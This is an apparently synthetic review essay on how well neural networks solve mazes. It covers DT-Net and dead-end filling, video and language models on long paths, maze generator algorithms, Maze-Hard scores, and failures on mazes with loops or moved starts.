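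The new icons made almost no difference. The model's scores at each maze size are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each score comes from about 50 mazes rather than the 250 in each part of the test set. If so, the 95% interval for a score of 44% runs from 31% to 58%, and the gap between the two sets of icons (44% and 36%) could easily be due to chance. But the new icon had to appear in the first frame. When Li and colleagues described it only in words, the model often drew an icon from training instead.

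Long paths were harder partly because the clips were too short. The model trained on 81-frame videos, which give 6.75 frames per move for a 12-move path but only 4.5 for an 18-move path. As Li and colleagues lengthened the clips from 61 to 121 frames, success rose steadily on both larger grids and longer paths. At 141 frames, success on the longer paths fell somewhat but stayed above its level at 81. The researchers attribute this drop to how the model represents each frame's position, which works poorly for clips much longer than those in training.

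Another version of the experiment fixed the number of frames per move at 5, 7, 9 or 11. Nine worked best for long paths. At eleven, the longest clips reached about 200 frames and success fell, though not on larger grids with ordinary path lengths. This version is less convincing than increasing the total number of frames for every maze, because it sets the clip's length from the length of the correct path, which a solver wouldn't normally know.

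In some of the longer clips, the character started in the wrong direction, stopped, turned round and took the right path. The training videos contained no such corrections. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works out the route as it goes, but they don't report how often the corrections occurred.

Li and colleagues also tried irregular mazes, which aren't built on a grid. The model had seen only horizontal and vertical movement, yet it sometimes moved the icon diagonally along the passages. They give no success rate and say only that it was lower than on ordinary mazes. They conclude that the model has learned to move towards the goal while avoiding collisions. This may well be right, but that rule of thumb fails in any maze where the path first leads away from the goal.

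Video generators that were not trained on mazes show the same weakness. Newman and colleagues found that path length predicted failure on 8×8 grids, but the density of lakes did not. The same held on 10×10 grids, where the correlation between path length and success was −0.79. Their main model, a larger version of Wan 2.2, solved most paths of up to 9 moves, even on large grids, but fewer than 10% of those with 13 moves or more. A second model, HunyuanVideo-1.5, almost never solved paths longer than 9 moves.

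The model can fail even on a very small grid when the path is long. The most direct evidence comes from only a handful of "detour" mazes, in which the gift was two cells from the elf but a wall of lakes forced the elf to take a long route. The model succeeded in 29% of the videos when the detour was 8 moves on a 4×4 grid, and in none when it was 12 moves on a 6×6 grid. In most of the failures on the 4×4 grid, the gift slid towards the elf.

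How much more computation helps a video generator depends on how it is used. These models start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps, improving the entire clip at once. Newman and colleagues found that after 5 of 40 steps, the movement in the unfinished clips already closely resembled the final movement (93% on their measure of similarity). The remaining steps mostly sharpened the picture, whereas DT-Net's extra steps help to find the path. Trying more samples of starting noise and joining several clips together did help. Clip length can't be the only limit, though, because on paths of 14 moves or more, joining clips raised success only from 2.4% to 14.6%, as errors in one clip carried over to the next.

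### Language models can solve both halves of a path and still fail the whole

Language models write out their moves one after another, so they don't run out of frames, but they still have trouble with long paths. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 elf-and-lakes grids, from 3×3 to 6×6. Start and goal were never more than 5 rows or columns apart. The model received the start, goal and lakes as coordinates. Some versions of the model gave only the moves. Others first wrote out their reasoning, either as a description of each choice with the new positions after each move, or as the steps of the A* search algorithm.

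| What the model writes | 3×3 to 6×6 | 7×7 to 10×10, start and goal anywhere | 7×7 to 10×10, at least 6 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the moves | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Descriptions and positions | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Steps of A* | 98% | 89% | 74% |

The model that writes only the moves almost always failed when the start and goal were farther apart than in training. Its moderately good results on larger grids, shown in the middle column, came mostly from problems where that distance was still within the training range.

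To keep grid size constant between training and testing, Neuhaus and colleagues then placed the small training grids at random positions inside 10×10 grids and trained new models on these. The version that wrote only the moves solved 43% of test grids when the start and goal were 5 apart, but only 1% when they were 6 apart. A general method would be unlikely to fail so suddenly at the limit of the training data. The version that wrote out A* declined more gradually, from 89% at a distance of 5 to 46% at 9. For the version with descriptions and positions, training on every shortest path for each grid instead of just one raised average success at distances of 6 to 9 from 55% to 85%.

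The shape of the path also affected accuracy. Every move on a shortest path that uses only two directions, such as right and down, brings the player closer to the goal, but a path that needs a third direction includes at least one move away from it. On grids of the training sizes, the model that wrote out A* solved 88% of mazes when the shortest path needed three directions and 52% when it needed all four. On larger grids, the figures were 48% and 17%. When the path needed at least eight turns, the model solved 10% on the training sizes and 1% on larger grids. Adding 1,000 training examples with four-direction paths raised accuracy on such paths in larger grids from 17% to 55%, so the model could learn them but had not learned the method from the A* steps alone.

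Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, looked more closely at why networks fail on long paths. They first trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on random walks through several maps, so that it learned which places were next to each other. They then trained it to give shortest paths, but only on one map of 2,000 places. Given only the names of a start and a goal, it had to output the moves straight away.

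On three other maps, the model found over 90% of shortest paths when those paths were no longer than the ones in training. The second stage of training had not used these maps, but the earlier random walks had covered them. The result therefore shows that the model could transfer path-finding from one familiar map to another, not that it could solve a maze it had never seen.

On longer paths the model did much worse, whether or not the map was new. There are two possible reasons. A longer path is more likely to contain a difficult stretch, or the model may be unable to put together stretches that it can solve separately. Tong and colleagues told these apart by cutting each long path in two and asking for each half on its own. The probability of success then splits into two parts:

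```
P(whole) = P(whole | both halves) × P(both halves)
           + P(whole, but not both halves)
```

| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path correct, if both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

As the paths grew longer, the share of cases in which the network solved both halves fell by only 5 points, but the share of those cases in which it also solved the whole path fell by 22. Difficult stretches therefore explain little of the decline. The main problem was combining the halves, even though this takes no extra search, since the shortest path through a point on the route is the two halves joined.

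Adding paths of 32 and 34 moves as about 1% of the training data raised success on 30-move paths to nearly 90%. Adding paths of 22 and 24 moves helped little, even at 12% of the data, and adding paths of 80 moves reduced success. Reinforcement learning didn't overcome the limit. Taking the shortest of ten answers raised success at all lengths, but success still declined as paths got longer. The model seems to have learned to plan up to roughly the path lengths in its training data.

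*Lost in Aggregation* identifies maze size as the main cause of failure in language models. It compared three levels of difficulty, which differed in the amount of branching, the number of dead ends and the length of misleading branches. Success was between 30% and 32% at all three levels on 5×5 mazes, and between 10% and 14% on 7×7 mazes. This may still be consistent with the earlier results, because larger mazes also tend to have longer paths, so path length could explain the effect of size. Most individual moves were legal even when the whole answer was wrong, which fits the idea that the models struggle to put a long path together.

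### How do general-purpose models cope as mazes grow?

Published tests of general-purpose models on increasingly large mazes lag well behind current models. DeepSeek-V3, the best model in *Lost in Aggregation*, scored 96% on 3×3 mazes and 6% on 10×10 mazes, but it is already an old model.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, on pictures of mazes without giving them any special training. GPT-5.2 solved 18.4% of 3×3 mazes, 8.4% of 8×8 mazes and none with paths of 13 moves or more. We can learn little about the effect of maze size from these scores, because a 3×3 maze has so few routes that failing four times out of five suggests a problem with reading the picture. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are not a reliable guide to what the best current models can do.

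The format of the maze can greatly affect how many mazes a model solves. In experiments by Neuhaus and colleagues, the version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that wrote only the moves solved 60% of larger grids given as coordinates but 31% of the same grids given as pictures. Qwen3.5-2B, a newer and smaller model, did far better from coordinates with no maze training. It solved 98% of grids from 3×3 to 6×6, 89% of those from 7×7 to 10×10, and 78% when start and goal were at least 6 apart.

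Fine-tuning this model on small grids sometimes made it worse on large ones. After training to list the positions at each move, it solved 61% of the grids whose start and goal were far apart, down from 78%. Training it on A* steps instead raised the figure to 83%. But the 4-billion-weight version solved only 47% of the small grids before fine-tuning, so the scores of models that haven't been fine-tuned may partly reflect how they format their answers.

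### A learned procedure or a local rule?

DT-Net's perfect scores show that it learned a procedure it can repeat. It was trained only on mazes of 25 cells, so it could not have solved 100 mazes of 2,500 cells through stored answers or familiarity with typical routes. It also needed more steps for larger mazes, as an algorithm would.

But a very simple procedure would do the same. In a maze image, dead-end filling repeatedly closes any open square that has only one open neighbour and isn't the start or the goal. Whether to close a square depends on its four neighbours, each open or closed, so there are at most 16 cases to learn. Small mazes contain practically all the cases that occur in large ones. For a network that applies the same weights at every square and every step, a 99×99 perfect maze is therefore hardly a new kind of problem, though it takes more rounds because some dead ends are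 longer.

A local rule can thus be a proper algorithm. How general it is remains in dispute, and larger perfect mazes can't settle that, because dead-end filling fails only when a maze has loops, and perfect mazes have none. Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net also fails on mazes with loops. Training on perfect mazes may favour dead-end filling because that method doesn't require counting. Breadth-first search in its usual form counts steps from the start, and in a large maze the counts exceed any seen in training.

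How much a size test can show also depends on the type of network. DT-Net's design makes it easy to extend a rule from small mazes to large ones. Language models and video generators can do this less easily, so success on larger mazes would be stronger evidence of a general method for them, provided the paths are also longer. The evidence so far suggests limited methods. Tong and colleagues suggest that their model relies on moving to a neighbouring place in the direction of the goal, which is close to what Li and colleagues propose for their video model. Long paths that repeatedly lead away from the goal would test both ideas better than larger grids would.

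Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes, some of which had loops. These networks solved more mazes overall but generalised less well to larger ones. This suggests that DT-Net's success on larger mazes probably depended on the simple rule that perfect mazes allow. If it had come from a method that works on all mazes, more varied training data should not have weakened it.

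## Does it matter which algorithm generated the mazes?

The iterative networks in the size tests were trained on mazes generated by randomised depth-first search. Other algorithms also make perfect mazes, but with different typical shapes, so a network could learn a pattern that holds for one algorithm's mazes but not for another's. Ivanitskiy and colleagues include several generators in their library because switching between them can produce subtle or pronounced shifts in the distribution of mazes.

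### How four generators carve a maze

All four algorithms start with every wall closed, then open walls until the cells are connected. *How to Generate Perfect Mazes?* (Bellot, Cautrès and colleagues, 2021) describes each algorithm step by step.

Randomised depth-first search starts by marking a random cell. At each step it picks a random unmarked neighbour of the current cell, removes the wall between the two, marks the neighbour and moves into it. When the current cell has no unmarked neighbours, the algorithm goes back one cell and tries again. It stops when it has marked every cell.

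Prim's algorithm marks one random cell and grows the maze outwards from it. It repeatedly picks a random unmarked cell next to the marked region, opens a wall between the two and marks the cell.

Kruskal's algorithm works all over the lattice at once. It shuffles the list of walls and goes through it in order. If no route yet joins the cells on either side of a wall, it opens the wall. Otherwise it leaves the wall closed, because opening it would make a loop.

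Wilson's algorithm marks one cell, then takes a random walk from any unmarked cell. Whenever the walk crosses its own track, the algorithm erases the loop. When the walk reaches a marked cell, the algorithm opens the walls along the remaining route and marks its cells. It then starts another walk from an unmarked cell.

### What each generator leaves behind

Only Wilson's algorithm makes every perfect maze equally likely. *Maze Creation*, a set of University of Illinois course notes, explains informally that each walk can be of any length, so the algorithm doesn't favour short connections. Algorithms that add one connection at a time, such as Prim's and Kruskal's, favour short routes because a long route takes more steps to complete. However, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that Wilson's algorithm took about 4 seconds per maze on lattices larger than 32×32 cells, compared with 0.13 seconds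 for depth-first search.

The differences show up even on tiny lattices. A lattice of 2×3 cells has 15 perfect mazes, and eight of them are a single corridor with no junction. Wilson's algorithm therefore produces a single corridor 53% of the time, compared with 50% for Kruskal's and 72% for depth-first search from a random cell.

Depth-first search can't produce some mazes. Of the 192 perfect mazes of 3×3 cells, 80 have a junction of three or more passages in the centre cell. The other eight cells form a ring, and once the search leaves the centre, it reaches every unvisited cell in the ring before it backtracks to the centre. The centre therefore never gets a second exit, so the search can't generate any of these 80 mazes.

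On large lattices, the typical figures are roughly these:

| Generator | Dead ends, share of cells | Average stretch between junctions or dead ends | Cells on the path between opposite corners of a 100×100 lattice | All perfect mazes equally likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 10% | 5 moves | 1,900 | No |
| Wilson's | 29% | under 2 moves | 450 | Yes |
| Kruskal's | 30% | under 2 moves | 410 | No |
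| Prim's, as described above | 36% | under 2 moves | 230 | No |

The third column follows from the second. A plain corridor has two dead ends, each three-way junction adds one, and each crossroads adds two. If crossroads are rare, a maze therefore has about as many junctions as dead ends. If a fraction *d* of its cells are dead ends, the stretches between these points average about 1/(2*d*) moves.

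The paths in Prim's mazes are nearly direct, since any path between opposite corners of a 100×100 lattice uses at least 199 cells. Depth-first search makes much longer paths, but these aren't necessarily harder to find. Bellot and colleagues generated 1,000 mazes of 40×40 cells with each algorithm and scored their difficulty from path length, turns and side branches. Wilson's mazes averaged 35, Kruskal's 34, depth-first mazes 32 and Prim's 25. They placed the start and goal as far apart as possible, and they note that the long solutions of depth-first mazes then have only short side branches, which makes the route almost obvious.

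The name "Prim's" also covers several algorithms, so a paper that gives only that name hasn't fully specified how its mazes were generated. The original version gives every wall a random number at the start and always opens the lowest-numbered wall on the edge of the maze built so far. With the same numbers, Kruskal's algorithm produces exactly the same maze, because both find the one spanning tree with the lowest total. Switching between these two therefore doesn't change the distribution of mazes. *Mazes for Programmers*, a 2015 book by Jamis Buck, reports about 30% dead ends for Wilson's algorithm and about 45% for "true Prim's". The version with numbered walls produces far fewer than that, so Buck's program probably numbers the cells instead.

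### How a network could exploit the generator

The binary tree algorithm, another generator that Bellot and colleagues describe, shows how far this can go. For each cell it opens either the right-hand wall or the bottom wall, chosen at random. At the right and bottom edges, it takes whichever of the two is available. Here is a maze of 4×4 cells made this way:

```
S . . # . . .
# # . # # # .
. # . . . # .
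. # # # . # .
. . . . . # .
# # # # . # .
. . . . . . G
```

Every cell except the bottom right corner has exactly one opening to the right or downwards. If the goal is always in that corner, the rule "go right if you can, otherwise go down" solves every maze from any start without searching. A network that learned this rule would score perfectly on new mazes from the same generator, including larger ones, but would fail on most mazes from the other four generators.

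Mazes from the four main generators have weaker regularities, but a network can still use them. In Prim's mazes, the path rarely strays far from the direct line, so choosing the exit that points towards the goal works unusually well. Many of the dead ends are also short, so a network that can carry out only a few rounds of dead-end filling would clear most of them, but it would fail to fill the longer side branches of a depth-first maze.

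In depth-first mazes, about 90% of cells are corridors or dead ends, where a solver that doesn't turn back has no choice to make. A model that follows corridors and guesses at junctions would therefore get most moves right, which is one more reason to distrust partial credit.

Training on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm is a partial remedy, because the algorithm can produce any perfect maze. But on a large lattice, it so rarely produces mazes with the long corridors typical of depth-first search that a training set would contain practically none.

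### Maze-Hard, HRM and TRM

Much recent work uses a single fixed set of mazes, Maze-Hard, which was introduced in 2025 with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network of about 27 million weights. The set has 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing, each 30×30 squares including walls. These are not perfect mazes, and most have many equally short paths.

HRM repeatedly runs a fast part for several steps and then updates a slow part once. Only the slow part's state produces the answer. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces both parts with one two-layer network of about 7 million weights. TRM keeps a draft answer and a separate working state. In the maze version, it updates the working state four times using the maze and the draft, then updates the draft once. It does this three times per segment and runs 16 segments, for a total of 240 passes through the network.

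Both models process the whole maze at once, so information can cross it in a single step. As Salvatori and colleagues point out, recursive transformers like these are tied to a fixed input size. This rules out the size tests that DT-Net passed, but the models could still be tested on mazes from a different generator.

HRM doesn't seem to need many segments for mazes. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that when HRM succeeds, it nearly always finds the solution very early. In some failures, its internal state is drawn towards a wrong answer.

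Scores on Maze-Hard have risen quickly:

| Network | Weights | Score | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 74.5% | Exact match |
| TRM, as first published | 7 million | 85.3% | Exact match |
| TRM with corrected training answers | 6.8 million | 94.5% | Exact match |
| STRM, a simplified TRM | 6.8 million | 94.2% | Exact match |
| Adaptive neural cellular automaton | 256,000 | 94.2% | Valid and optimal path |

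With 1,000 test mazes, a score of 94% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so the last three scores are effectively tied. More computation can also raise scores. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) describes a network that nearly matches TRM after 16 steps, the number used in training, and outperforms it after 24.

TRM's jump from 85% to 94.5% probably has little to do with better path-finding. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) found a fault in how TRM's code made extra training examples. The code rotated or mirrored each maze together with its stored path, so the path usually no longer followed the search program's tie-breaking rule. TRM scored 84.6% without the extra examples and 11.7% with them. When Glass and colleagues solved each rotated maze afresh with the original tie-breaking rule, the score rose to 94.5%. They also changed some training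 settings, so the correction may not account for the whole gain.

The method of choosing reference answers is therefore part of the training distribution, just like the generator. Scores are higher when a maze has only one correct path. Salvatori and colleagues' network, which has 32,000 weights, solved 99.9% of Maze-Unique, although dead-end filling is enough to solve that set.

The 94.5% is also slightly inflated, because Glass and colleagues tested each TRM run on the test mazes at 20 points in training and took the best result. One run peaked at 94.0% and ended at 72.1%, while the other peaked at 95.0% and ended at 93.8%.

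Even with these reservations, the scores rule out simple memorisation. They provide very little evidence of how well the networks would solve mazes with other corridor shapes or wall densities, because the test mazes share whatever regularities the training mazes have.

### A network trained on Maze-Hard meets Prim's mazes

Spitznagel and Keuper ran the most direct test of a changed generator. They trained an adaptive neural cellular automaton on Maze-Hard, then tested it without retraining on 1,000 new mazes from a randomised Prim-style generator.

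Unlike an ordinary neural cellular automaton, which reads a fixed patch around each square, the adaptive version also chooses where to look. For each square **p**, it reads nine points and combines them as

```
P(s, p) = Σₙ wₙ · mₙ(p) · s(p + pₙ + Δpₙ(p))
```

where *s* is the current state of the grid and **p**ₙ are the nine positions of a 3×3 patch. The shift Δ**p**ₙ moves each reading point elsewhere, and *m*ₙ, between 0 and 2, sets how much that point counts. The network computes both from the current state, so they differ from square to square and from step to step. Three such readers work in parallel, and a small network turns their readings into the update. A square in a long corridor could, for example, read from far along it instead of waiting for the information to arrive.

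On Maze-Hard, this version found optimal paths in 94.2% of mazes, compared with 77.5% without the adjustable weights *m*ₙ and 0.1% with a fixed 3×3 patch. Spitznagel and Keuper conclude that purely local reading is insufficient. That seems too strong, since the automaton of Etcheverry and colleagues also reads only a 3×3 patch and scored 94.7%. The short training runs of 18 to 24 steps are a more likely cause of the 0.1% result.

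The change of generator did no harm:

| Test mazes | Valid path | Valid and optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Maze-Hard, 30×30 squares | 98.6% | 94.2% |
| Prim-style, 30×30 squares | 100% | 99.4% |
| Prim-style, 20×20 squares | 100% | 100% |

The network produced no invalid paths on 1,000 Prim-style 30×30 mazes, so its true failure rate on such mazes is probably below 0.3%. The network has not learned a rule that works only on Maze-Hard's layouts, which is a meaningful result for a model trained on 1,000 mazes.

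The Prim-style result is weaker evidence for a general method, because the new mazes were evidently easier. Scores rose, as one would expect if the paths were short and direct. The Maze-Hard figures are averages over five training runs, while the Prim-style figures seem to come from one trained network, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The main comparison also kept the size at 30×30, and the only other size with scores is smaller. Spitznagel and Keuper made a video of the network on a 40×40 Prim-style maze but report no success rate for that size.

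The gap between 100% valid and 99.4% optimal is odd, because the two scores should be equal in perfect mazes, which have no loops. Either some of these Prim-style mazes have loops, or the validity check passes solutions with a few stray marked squares beside the path. If the mazes have no loops, dead-end filling would solve all of them.

Depth-first search could generate mazes with longer, more winding paths than those in Maze-Hard, which would make a harder test. Training on Prim's mazes and testing on Maze-Hard would also be more informative, because a network that had learned to rely on direct paths would fail.

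### Depth-first and Wilson mazes for video generators

*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that generate images and video, includes mazes generated by depth-first search and by Wilson's algorithm. It has 240 mazes, with three levels of difficulty and four arrangements of start and goal. Each model made five attempts per maze. An attempt counted only if it left the maze unaltered, crossed no walls and reached the goal.

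Google's video generator Veo-3 succeeded in 3.67% of attempts, while Sora-2 and Wan 2.2 never succeeded. The best image generator, Nano-banana Pro, reached 9.17%. Gemini 3 Pro, which answered in text, solved 59.33%.

These scores are too low to allow much comparison of the two generators. Veo-3's 3.67% is 44 successes out of 1,200. Even if the attempts were independent, chance alone would split 44 successes between the generators 28 to 16 or more unevenly about one time in ten. Dividing them again by difficulty leaves only a handful in each group. The scoring method probably matters far more than the generator. Sora-2 solved 87% of 3×3 mazes in Deng's test, which judged the last frame, but none of the mazes in MMGR, whose easy level also includes 3×3 mazes.

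A clear gap in performance between depth-first and Wilson mazes would only show which mazes are harder. It would not measure a distribution shift, because the models' training data are unknown and neither generator can be treated as the familiar one. Longer paths could explain the gap, since video generators already struggle with them.

Few studies seem to train on one known generator and test on another. A fuller experiment would train a separate network on each generator's mazes and test every network on all of them, with path lengths matched so that differences in difficulty aren't mistaken for effects of familiarity. Kruskal's algorithm and the numbered-wall version of Prim's would make a good control because their mazes have the same distribution, so any difference in a network's scores on those two test sets must come from noise or a mistake in the code.

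## What happens when mazes have loops or the start moves?

Switching to another generator changes several properties of a maze at once. When Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net and PI-Net, the two iterative networks from the size tests, they kept the depth-first generator and changed only the start position or the number of loops. A person would hardly notice either change, but both made the networks fail.

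### Moving the start

Every training maze had a dead-end start, with exactly one open neighbour. For the test, Knutson and colleagues picked the start at random from all cells except the goal and its neighbours. On 9×9 mazes, this reduced accuracy from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. With 100 mazes per test, the 95% intervals are 63% to 80% for DT-Net and 88% to 97% for PI-Net, so DT-Net is clearly more sensitive to the start position.

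The true effect is somewhat larger, because some random starts are dead ends. If one in ten random starts is a dead end, DT-Net failed on about 31% of the mazes that differed from its training mazes. Accuracy fell further when the start had more open neighbours, and running the networks for longer didn't help.

The failure rate stayed fairly stable as the mazes grew. Larger mazes have more junctions, so the rate would have risen if the networks risked a mistake at each one. The stable rate suggests that the trouble arises in one place. This fits the examples that Knutson and colleagues show, where the mistakes are often in or right next to the start cell. But they found no consistent pattern, and in some mazes large parts of the path were missing.

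### Adding loops

The number of loops depends on a setting called percolation, the probability *p* that the program opens each wall in a perfect maze.

DT-Net's accuracy dropped steeply as soon as *p* rose above zero, and PI-Net's results were nearly identical. Extra steps made no difference here either. DT-Net's answers didn't change after 30 steps, so its errors weren't caused by too few steps, as they would be on a very large maze.

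### Dead-end filling by hand

The wrong answers all still contained the loops. Dead-end filling also leaves loops in place, because it closes only squares with a single open neighbour. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that removing a dead end preserves the solution and can turn its neighbour into a new dead end, so the method works in rounds.

Here is a perfect maze of 4×4 cells. On the right, each number gives the round in which a square closes, and asterisks mark the squares that stay open:

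```
S . . . . . .        S * * 6 5 4 3
# # . # # # .        # # * # # # 2
. . . . . # .        5 6 * * * # 1
. # # # . # #        4 # # # * # #
. # . # . . .        3 # 1 # * * *
. # . # . # .        2 # 2 # 6 # *
. # . . . # G        1 # 3 4 5 # G
```

Round 1 closes the ends of the three side branches. This exposes three new dead ends, which round 2 closes, and so on. After six rounds, only the path is left.

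Now open the # at the right-hand end of the fourth row:

```
S . . . . . .        S * * * * * *
# # . # # # .        # # * # # # *
. . . . . # .        5 6 * * * # *
. # # # . # .        4 # # # * # *
. # . # . . .        3 # 1 # * * *
. # . # . # .        2 # 2 # 6 # *
. # . . . # G        1 # 3 4 5 # G
```

The branch in the upper right now rejoins the path just above G, which makes a loop of eight cells and gives two routes of six moves each. Every cell on the loop has at least two open neighbours, so none of them closes. The method stops with both routes marked, and further rounds change nothing.

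A single loop anywhere in the maze is enough to cause this, even if it is far from the path. With (*g* − 1)² walls for percolation to open, the expected success rate is therefore (1 − *p*)^((*g* − 1)²):

| Percolation | 5×5 cells (9×9 squares) | 10×10 cells (19×19 squares) | 25×25 cells (49×49 squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 44% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 44% | 2% | 0% |
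| 0.1 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 0% | 0% |

A network that relied on dead-end filling would therefore show the steep drop that DT-Net shows.

### DT-Net makes almost exactly the same mistakes

To check this, Knutson and colleagues wrote a dead-end-filling program and compared its answers with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values. The two gave the same answer on 98.8% of the mazes, including some where that answer was wrong.

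The matching wrong answers are important because there are many ways to get a looped maze wrong, and two unrelated methods would be very unlikely to give wrong answers that are identical in every square. Matching answers on a perfect maze are less informative, since any two working solvers agree there.

PI-Net's answers rarely matched the output of dead-end filling exactly. They looked like that output with some stretches missing, especially when the maze was large or had many loops. An answer counts as a mismatch if a few pixels differ, so the low agreement understates how similar PI-Net is to dead-end filling.

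There is also some evidence that the network takes the same steps, which identical answers alone don't prove. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a blog post about research done in February 2023, describes a network of the same type as DT-Net. Its author trained the network on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a 33×33 maze and plotted the output after each of 40 steps. The dead ends went dark first, and the darkness spread back along the corridors. It spread past a junction only after all but one of the branches had gone dark. The author recognised the method as dead-end filling only afterwards, from an encyclopedia article. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, another post, reports the same behaviour under the name "back-filling".

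### The start position counts against a full match

Dead-end filling solves every perfect maze, wherever the start is and however many exits it has, because the algorithm treats the start only as a square it must not close. DT-Net fails on 28% of perfect 9×9 mazes with a random start, so it must use a different rule that gives nearly the same results when the start is a dead end. Knutson and colleagues accordingly say that DT-Net has learned the algorithm only approximately.

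The blog post suggests a possible reason for the difference. It describes the network as spreading a positive mark outwards from the start and the goal, and a negative mark from the dead ends. If the start has only one exit, that exit must be on the path, so the network can mark it without checking where it leads. If there are two exits, the network could mark both in the same way. This would explain why the mistakes cluster around the start, but it is still a guess.

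One way to test this would be to swap the colours of the start and the goal in the mazes that DT-Net gets wrong. The correct path stays the same, so any change in the answer would show that the network treats the two ends differently. The cellular automaton that Etcheverry and colleagues trained on the same kind of maze would make a good comparison, because its input marks both ends with the same symbol, so it can't have learned a rule that applies only to the start.

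### Did the training data specify the task?

DT-Net's training data don't determine how it should solve mazes with loops. In a perfect maze, which has no loops, "the only path", "the shortest path" and "whatever is left after removing the dead ends" are all the same squares. Each of the 50,000 training examples fits all three descriptions, so the data give no reason to prefer one, a problem known as underspecification. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* makes the related point that the task in such mazes is to find any path, not the shortest one.

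However, every training answer was also a single line without branches. A ring is not a route, whether or not the task calls for the shortest one. Two tests can show how far underspecification accounts for the network's errors.

The first is to accept any valid path. Knutson and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it is as short as possible, so a network that had learned to find any path could be marked wrong for a valid answer. Their other implicit network, IT-Net, sometimes draws a valid path that is too long. On one looped maze, its path had length 11 when the shortest had length 8. But accepting any valid path would hardly help DT-Net, because a line that splits and rejoins is not a valid path.

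The second test is to use loops that don't offer another route. Go back to the perfect maze above and open the second # in its fifth row instead. Dead-end filling now gives this:

```
S . . . . . .        S * * 6 5 4 3
# # . # # # .        # # * # # # 2
. . . . . # .        5 6 * * * # 1
. # # # . # #        4 # # # * # #
. # . . . . .        3 # * * * * *
. # . # . # .        2 # * # * # *
. # . . . # G        1 # * * * # G
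```

The new loop touches the path at a single cell. Going round it leads back to that cell, so there is still only one path that doesn't visit a cell twice, and it is also the shortest. Dead-end filling marks the whole loop as well as this path. Knutson and colleagues group their results by size and percolation, and don't separate mazes with this kind of loop. DT-Net matches dead-end filling so closely that it probably fails on these mazes too, and its answers would be wrong whether the task is to find the only path or the shortest one.

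Underspecification therefore explains how DT-Net could learn its rule, but it doesn't make the answers acceptable. The rule, dead-end filling, is at least consistent. It marks every square you could pass on a walk from start to goal without turning back on the spot, and on perfect mazes these squares are exactly the path. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures may be goal misgeneralisation, in which a network competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

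### Training on mazes with a few loops

The obvious remedy is to include loops in the training data, so that the examples show what to do with them. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on 9×9 mazes with different percolation values, using 100,000 mazes each time and keeping a tenth of them for validation. They compared three designs:

| Network | Weights | How it computes |
|---|---|---|
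| DT-Net | 0.78 million | Repeats one block for as many steps as the experimenter allows |
| IT-Net | 1.37 million | Repeats one block until its internal state stops changing |
| FF-Net | 8.89 million | Passes the maze once through 30 different layers |

IT-Net is an implicit version of DT-Net. It replaced PI-Net, whose training code was hard to adapt. Its training used a shortcut that calculates weight updates from the final step alone, instead of tracing back through all the steps.

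When trained only on loop-free mazes, DT-Net solved larger loop-free mazes without a mistake, while IT-Net did best on mazes with loops. FF-Net had the most weights but did not do best on either kind of maze.

Raising the training percolation from 0 to 0.01 greatly improved accuracy across the full range of test mazes, especially for DT-Net. Some improvement was to be expected because most of the test mazes had loops, but it was surprising that such a small increase was enough. *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes* (Knutson, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments, concludes that adding loops to relatively few training mazes makes the model switch to a different algorithm.

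Loops are "relatively few" when averaged over all the mazes, but the networks still had plenty of examples to learn from. At *p* = 0.01, 15% of 5×5 mazes have at least one loop, so the networks trained on about 13,000 looped mazes.

However, as the training percolation rose and the mazes had more loops, the new DT-Net and IT-Net became less able to solve mazes larger than those in training. Their answers were also less consistent, and Knutson and colleagues couldn't match them to any known algorithm. The published paper is more cautious than the thesis. It treats the sudden improvement as a possible sign of a new algorithm and concludes that the resulting models "do not appear to behave algorithmically".

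A simpler explanation would account for both the gain and the drawback. The networks may have learned something close to dead-end filling, plus a way to handle small loops. To choose which way to go around a loop, a solver has to compare the lengths of the two routes, and on a 5×5 lattice both are short. A network could learn the comparisons that occur there without learning to compare distances in general. It would then do well on small looped mazes and fail on larger ones, where loops can be much longer. If this explanation is right, the networks should still do well on large mazes in which every loop is short.

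Part of the decline with size may also come from the test itself. At a fixed percolation, a larger maze has many more loops, so a network has more chances to fail even if it handles each loop as well as it does in a smaller maze.

After training on looped mazes, DT-Net and IT-Net generalised about equally well, although their designs and training methods differ. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training data matters more than the choice of model. This seems reasonable for these two models, but the evidence is limited. The researchers tried many settings for each design and kept the best-performing versions, so small differences between the designs mean little.

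### Mazes with several shortest paths

Loops can also make two routes equally short, like the two six-move routes above. Storing only one of them as the reference answer affects training as well as scoring. Suppose that the reference answer takes each route in half of the examples, and consider a square that lies on only one of them. If the network outputs the number *q* for this square, where 1 means "path" and 0 means "not path", its average squared error is

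```
½(q − 1)² + ½q²
```

which is smallest when *q* = ½. The best strategy under this score is to mark both routes at half strength, which isn't a path at all. The same happens with cross-entropy, the other common way of scoring each square.

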